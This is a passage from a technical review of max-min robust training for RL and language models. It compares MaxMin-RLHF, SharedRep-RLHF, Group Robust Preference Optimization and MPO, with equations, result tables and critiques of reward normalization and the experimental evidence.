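| Pandemic: ORPO | −1.04 | −5,310,000 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Pandemic: ORPO* | 1.18 | −4,460,000 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Pandemic: Max-Min | 1.25 | −63 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Pandemic: Linear Max-Min | 3.65 | −682,000 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

Each max-min method does best against the kind of adversary it trained with. Linear Max-Min also achieves good true rewards, but its worst-case reward becomes negative when the adversary can use features that were missing during training.

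Max-Min's worst-case scores of −268 and −63 are also far below the reference policy's, which is exactly 0 because every allowed reward gives that policy an average of 0. Copying the reference policy would therefore have been more robust, which the comparison with ORPO does not show. If the network can represent something close to the reference policy, the max-min value is about 0 or higher, so Max-Min is far from optimal.

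The same pattern holds in the other three tasks, where Max-Min's worst-case scores of −1.71 for blood glucose control, −1.37 for watering tomatoes in a grid world and −0.10 for language-model training are all better than ORPO's. ORPO* has a better worst-case score than Max-Min on the tomato task, at −1.09, and ORPO has a higher true reward than Max-Min on the language-model task, 8.30 against 5.38.

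Some of the numbers also don't match the closed form. For a fixed policy, $\rho$ affects only the two coefficients in the closed form, so the traffic policy's score of −22 at $\rho=0.9$ implies about −57 at $\rho=0.1$, but the paper reports −2,795. Errors in the estimated visit ratios may explain the mismatch, so the ranking of the methods is safer to rely on than the size of the gaps between them.

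Performance also depends on the $\rho$ used for training. In traffic, Max-Min earns a higher true reward than the reference policy at $\rho=0.3$ and $0.4$ but a lower one at all the other values from 0.1 to 0.8. ORPO beats the reference policy at six of eight equivalent settings. The paper selects $\rho$ by worst-case score, which doesn't require knowing the true reward, and recommends starting with a moderate value.

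#### How the adversarial weights move

The linear adversary's weights show which features a policy is most vulnerable on. Against the final Max-Min policy in traffic, the weights are 0.01 on speed, 0.02 on acceleration and 0.96 on headway. Against Linear Max-Min, they are 0.64, 0.07 and 0.76. A designer might therefore first check whether the proxy rewards headway correctly.

During training on the pandemic task, the weights stay spread over several features and shift as the policy changes. The weight on infections sometimes spikes but doesn't dominate. In traffic, the adversary concentrates on fewer features and reacts less to changes in the policy. The paper interprets the shifts as the adversary finding new weaknesses. But an adversary without memory also reacts immediately to errors in the estimated visit ratios, and the two players could be cycling, so we can't tell from the weights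 alone which explanation is right.

### Measuring the distance from the optimum

Park and colleagues compared their constrained algorithm with the exact optimum from linear programming on small random problems with $\gamma=0.8$, and the algorithm's value was off by 0.004 on average. With the max-min weights fixed at equal values, the error was 0.657. An intermediate entropy coefficient worked best, with errors of 0.061 at $\tau=0.1$, 0.004 at 0.03 and 0.021 at 0.001. Park and colleagues suggest that the weights converge too slowly at small $\tau$ for the 3,000 updates allowed.

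No such optimum is available for the neural experiments. For any weights $w$, $L(w)$ is an upper bound on the max-min value, but computing it requires solving a large reinforcement-learning problem exactly. Training another network on the mixed reward gives only a lower estimate of $L(w)$, since that network may also be suboptimal. If the new network scores much higher than the old one, the old policy and weights are not a saddle point. Otherwise the comparison is inconclusive, because both networks may have missed the same better policy.

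Comparing algorithms also doesn't show how close the best one is to the optimum. ARAM's −1160 in Base-4 shows that ERAM's −1387 is at least 227 below the optimum, apart from sampling error, but it doesn't limit how far ARAM falls short. In Four-Room that gap can be bounded, but only by using the map, because the algorithm doesn't compute a bound. The map contains only two items of the first type, so no policy's lowest return can exceed 2, and ARAM's 1.80 is within 0.2 of the optimum.

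## Experiments with language models trained on several reward models

A language model receives a prompt $x$ and produces a response $y$, so an episode amounts to a single decision, and discounting and distant states no longer matter. The rewards are the hard part, because developers have to learn them from people's judgements, and groups of people can disagree about which response is better.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which members of group $k$ prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r_k(x,y)-r_k(x,y'))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. RLHF then trains the language model on this reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because a reward model is unreliable on responses unlike those it learned from.

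### The KL-penalized objective

With one reward function per group, the max-min problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \min_k\ J_k(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x))\big],$$

where $J_k(\pi)$ is the average of $r_k(x,y)$ over prompts and the policy's responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model were uniform over responses, this would be the entropy bonus from earlier sections, with $\beta$ in place of $\tau$.

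For fixed weights $w$, the best unrestricted policy has a closed form:

$$\pi_w(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\sum_kw_kr_k(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z_w(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula, solve for the mixed reward and substitute it into the learner's score. The score becomes

$$\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\log Z_w(x)]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_w(\cdot|x))\big].$$

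The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is highest when $\pi=\pi_w$ for every prompt. This step needs unrestricted policies, because a network with shared parameters may not be able to match $\pi_w$ on all prompts at once.

The adversary then minimizes $\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\log Z_w(x)]$, a smooth convex function of only $K$ numbers. Each $w$ has exactly one best policy, so the indeterminacy from earlier sections disappears. But the formula is hard to use directly because $Z_w(x)$ sums over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ responses of 100 tokens.

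### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed the max-min objective for language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They show that a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies. They also prove a lower bound on how much a group loses from this averaging. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

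One experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices with 67% accuracy and the second's with 70%. Accuracy for the second group fell to 49% when the first was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. Most of the drop in accuracy happens as soon as one group is in the majority. If the groups hold equally strong, opposite views on a pair of responses, the average preference favors the larger group's choice, whether that group is twice or ten times as large.

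MaxMin-RLHF has two stages. The first learns $K$ reward models without knowing who belongs to which group, using a form of expectation-maximization:

1. Assign each user to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that user's choices.
2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of its assigned users.
3. Repeat until the assignments stop changing.

The algorithm had assigned all 60 simulated users, who came from two groups, to the right cluster after the fourth iteration. Real people probably fall into less distinct groups, and the algorithm needs the number of groups as an input.

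In the second stage, each iteration finds the group with the lowest expected reward and makes a PPO update on that group's reward minus the KL penalty. The adversary therefore puts all its weight on one group at a time, as in GGF-PPO. The KL penalty makes the learner's best response change smoothly with the weights, but the weights still jump whenever a different group comes to have the lowest expected reward.

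#### Results with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B

The smaller experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. The majority group, with 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority group preferred short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive and fairly short ones. These two preferences are easy to satisfy together, so the experiment is a weak test of how well MaxMin-RLHF resolves conflicts between preferences.

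The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, which has seven billion parameters, and three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with those of the original model on 50 prompts. The table gives the win rates in percent for the two groups in each pair. Ratios are the proportions of users from each group in the data for the single reward model.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
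|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF raises the lower win rate by 9 to 12 points over the 10:1 baseline. But its reward models appear to have been trained on data from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairer comparison is with the 1:1 baseline, where the gains are 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. With 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of these gains is convincing alone. However, MaxMin-RLHF is ahead for all six groups, which makes a small real advantage plausible.

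### A minority with little data

Those experiments leave out the common case in which a small group also supplies few comparisons. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) reduced the minority's share of the data to as little as 1%. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the error bound for a reward model trained on that group alone is about ten times the bound for one trained on all the data.

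They fix this by letting the groups share part of the reward model. One linear layer, trained on everyone's comparisons, extracts features that matter to people in general. Each group has its own small output layer, which combines these features into a reward. The policy still trains on the group with the lowest reward.

The experiments covered three tasks. One was single-turn dialogue. In another, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a majority that wanted short reviews and a minority that wanted reviews to be both short and positive. In the third, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved school mathematics problems. Both groups gave some credit for correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted detailed, Socratic explanations. The table shows the minority's average score on the reviews and the mathematics problems.

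| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin-RLHF | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training scores about 0.81 on the reviews when it uses the true rewards instead of learned ones. Reward-model errors therefore lower MaxMin-RLHF's score by 0.14 even with a 20% minority, more than the 0.08 it loses when the minority shrinks from 20% to 1%.

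On the mathematics task, sharing helps at minority shares of 10% and below, but MaxMin-RLHF scores higher at 15% and 20%, possibly because separate models, given enough data, capture what is specific to the minority better than a shared layer does. The scores are also erratic. MaxMin-RLHF does worse with a 5% minority than with 1%, and the gap is far larger than the stated uncertainties of 0.002 to 0.003, which probably don't cover the variation between training runs.

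### Group weights without reward models

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, skip the reward models. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the closed form in reverse. For a single reward, solving the formula for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so the policy itself predicts which one people will prefer. For a comparison in which people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss is

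$$\ell=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}{\pi(y^-|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}.$$

The robust version minimizes the largest average loss of any group. Each step draws a comparison from the pooled data. If it comes from group $k$, which supplied $N_k$ of the $N$ comparisons, the algorithm multiplies $w_k$ by $e^{\lambda N\ell/N_k}$, rescales the weights to sum to one, and takes a gradient step on the policy in proportion to $w_kN/N_k$. The factor $N/N_k$ compensates for drawing from small groups less often. This is the multiplicative update from earlier sections with losses instead of returns, so every group keeps some weight.

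#### The policy knows which group is asking

The prompt includes the group's label, so the policy can answer each group differently. This makes the problem much easier than the one MaxMin-RLHF addresses. In the running example, the policy can choose $a_1$ for the first group and $a_2$ for the second, and both groups get 3 instead of 1.5. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the policy, the max-min objective has the same solution as ordinary training. The adversary can help only when groups compete for the network's limited capacity or for influence during training.

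The convergence theorem covers log-linear policies, which correspond to fine-tuning only the last layer. The loss is then convex in the parameters $\theta$, so averaging them is justified, as it wasn't for the neural networks discussed earlier. The worst-group loss of the average of $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ approaches the optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. In the proof, the number of steps grows in proportion to $N/\min_kN_k$, which is 100 if the smallest group has 1% of the data. The theorem doesn't cover the algorithm as printed, which returns the last parameters instead of the average.

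#### Opinions from five countries

In their main experiment, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B to predict survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. They used identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with the squared loss $(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, which discourages the policy from becoming too certain. Over five random seeds, the robust version had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO, a smaller gap between the best and worst groups, and better accuracy for the worst group. In their plots, the weights move towards the second and fifth groups, which had the lowest accuracy at the start. If the numbering follows the list of countries, these are Egypt and Japan, which have two of the three largest datasets, so correcting for group size alone would not have helped them.

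The group weights moved slowly. The squared loss starts at 2,500 when $\beta=0.01$, and $\lambda$ was $5\times10^{-7}$. If one group's loss stayed 250 above another's, the ratio of their weights would take about 8,000 single-comparison updates to change by a factor of $e$.

In simulations with 300 comparisons and two groups, the robust methods usually had lower worst-group losses too. When the groups differed only in size, giving more weight to comparisons from the smaller group did almost as well. In two other settings, robust IPO lowered the worst-group loss but chose worse actions than ordinary IPO, as measured by the true rewards. A low loss means the policy predicts a group's choices well, which doesn't guarantee the group gets better responses.

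### Rewards without a common zero or scale

Finding the group with the lowest reward assumes that rewards from different models are on the same scale. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't ensure this, because it depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to all of a group's rewards therefore fits the data equally well. The size of those differences isn't comparable across groups either, because it depends on how consistently people choose as well as on how much they care.

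A badly calibrated reward model can therefore receive all the weight. If its scores are always below the others', its group counts as worst off whatever the policy does, and training optimizes the policy for that group alone. Calibration also affects a lemma that Mukherjee and colleagues use to count samples, which identifies the worst-off group as the one whose own best policy has the highest entropy. But subtracting 100 from all of a group's rewards can make it the worst off without changing its best policy, so the lemma can hold only for suitably normalized rewards.

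Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, list two common normalizations. One subtracts the lowest reward that any response to the prompt could get. The other, Z-normalization, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. They use a third,

$$\tilde r_k(x,y)=r_k(x,y)-\beta\log\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_k(x,y')/\beta}\big].$$

The subtracted term is the highest KL-penalized score that group $k$ could get on this prompt if the policy were optimized only for that group. The objective therefore changes from the lowest reward to the largest shortfall of any group from its own best score.

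Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often, $\beta=1$, and group 1 assigns them rewards of $(1,0)$. The table shows the max-min policy's probability of giving the first response.

| Group 2's rewards | No normalization | Wang and colleagues' normalization | Z-normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| (−10, −9) | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| (0, 10) | 73% | 12% | 50% |

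Wang and colleagues' method removes the effect of the rewards' offset but not of their scale. When group 2's rewards are multiplied by 10, the policy favours group 1 without normalization, but it favours group 2 with their method because a group with larger rewards can lose more reward. Z-normalization removes both effects, but it erases any real difference in how much the groups care.

#### Noise

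None of these normalizations fixes a noisy reward model. If a reward model has learned almost nothing, its rewards hardly vary, and Z-normalization scales the noise up to the same size as another group's real preferences. With Wang and colleagues' method, such a group's ideal policy is close to the starting model. The group then acts as an extra pull towards the starting model and can receive about half the weight in a two-group problem.

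Ramesh and colleagues' losses can have the same problem. If a group's comparisons are labeled by fair coin flips, its DPO loss can't fall below $\ln 2\approx0.69$, and the adversary shifts nearly all the weight to that group once the other groups' losses are lower. To limit this, they describe a compromise that minimizes a mixture of the average and the worst-group loss. With five groups and an equal mixture of the two, each group's total weight stays between 0.1 and 0.6. The mixture also gives less protection to a group that really is worst off.

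Subtracting an allowance for uncertainty doesn't reduce the weight on a noisy group. If the allowance is larger for groups with less data, those groups look worse off and gain weight. Mukherjee and colleagues subtract the same amount for every group, which discourages unfamiliar responses but doesn't change which group is worst.

### MPO: mixing policies after training

Wang and colleagues object that joint training on competing rewards is expensive and unstable. Their method, Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), first trains a separate policy $\pi_k$ for each preference, for example with DPO, and then combines these policies without further reinforcement learning. This works because of the closed form. Each normalized reward is $\tilde r_k=\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives

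$$\pi_w(y|x)\ \propto\ \prod_k\pi_k(y|x)^{w_k}.$$

With the same substitution, group $k$'s score becomes $-\beta$ times the KL divergence of the combined policy from $\pi_k$. MPO's objective is therefore to minimize the combined policy's largest divergence from any of the separate policies.

The adversary's objective is $\mathbb E_x\big[\log\sum_y\prod_k\pi_k(y|x)^{w_k}\big]$. MPO minimizes it by mirror descent, estimating the gradient at each step using one prompt and 40 responses from the starting model. It then outputs the average of the weight vectors over all steps. This average has only $K$ numbers and determines a single policy, so MPO does not need to store a policy from every step.

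The method needs enough sampled responses per prompt because the logarithm of a noisy average is biased. The theorem requires about $\delta^{-2}$ responses per step to reduce the final policy's KL error to $\delta$. The printed algorithm omits a division by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ that the objective requires when the responses come from the starting model.

#### Results with three preferences

In a test with LLaMA 3.2-3B, MPO balanced positive sentiment against brevity and settled on a weight of 0.386 for sentiment. The resulting policy had a better max-min objective than six policies with evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1.

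The main experiment used Qwen 2.5-7B and three preferences. The baselines were Reward Soups, which averages the parameters of the separately trained models, and MaxMin-RLHF with Z-normalized rewards. The table gives win rates in percent against the starting model, excluding ties, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Method | $\beta$ | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
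| Reward Soups | 0.1 | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 0.1 | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| MPO | 0.1 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| Reward Soups | 0.5 | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 0.5 | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| MPO | 0.5 | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

MPO has the highest minimum win rate at both settings. At $\beta=0.1$, however, all three methods made the model less helpful than the starting model, which would itself have had the highest minimum because its win rate against itself is 50%. At $\beta=0.5$, MPO is the only method that improves on the starting model for all three preferences, and it beats MaxMin-RLHF by 7 points. That gap may not come from the mixing itself, because MaxMin-RLHF used three publicly available reward models while MPO's policies learned directly from comparisons.

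At $\beta=0.1$, MPO gave almost no weight to the humorous policy because, according to Wang and colleagues, the harmless policy already scored well on the humour reward. But the GPT judges rated the harmless policy less funny than the starting model, with a win rate of 46.3%, and the helpful policy had a win rate of 39.1%. Yet a combination consisting almost entirely of these two reached 54.1%, so the judges and the reward model seem to measure different things. At $\beta=0.5$, however, leaving out the humorous policy lowered the normalized humour reward from 0.19 to −0.10.

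MPO avoids the joint reinforcement-learning run but still needs $K$ separate training runs and must keep $K$ policies in memory. Adding a preference requires finding new weights for all of them. Sampling from the product formula is also difficult, since its normalizing constant again sums over all responses. Combining the policies' next-token probabilities is easier but generally gives a different distribution, because it doesn't account for how much the policies differ later in the response.

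### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it optimizes | What it stores | Adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Lowest penalized reward | One policy, $K$ reward models | All on the worst group |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Lowest penalized reward, minus an allowance for uncertainty | One policy, one reward model with $K$ output layers | All on the worst group |
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | Largest error in predicting a group's choices | One policy that receives the group label | Multiplicative updates |
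| MPO | Largest shortfall from a group's own best | $K$ policies | Multiplicative updates, then averaged |

Some later work smooths the weights when groups keep their preference data on their own computers. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a server sends out responses in each PPO iteration, every group scores them locally, and the server combines the scores. The paper compares standard ways of combining them with one that adapts during training. *APPA* (2026) also gives every group an adaptive weight in each iteration. It criticizes both MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization for updating only on the worst group. That is accurate for MaxMin-RLHF, but the multiplicative weights in Ramesh and colleagues' Group Robust Preference Optimization never drop any group completely.

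These experiments do not test whether smoothing itself helps language models. MPO and MaxMin-RLHF set the weights differently, but they also differ in normalization, training method and source of rewards. A direct test would train the same policy twice on the same reward models, changing only the adversary's update, as the comparison of ERAM with GGF-PPO did for traffic lights.
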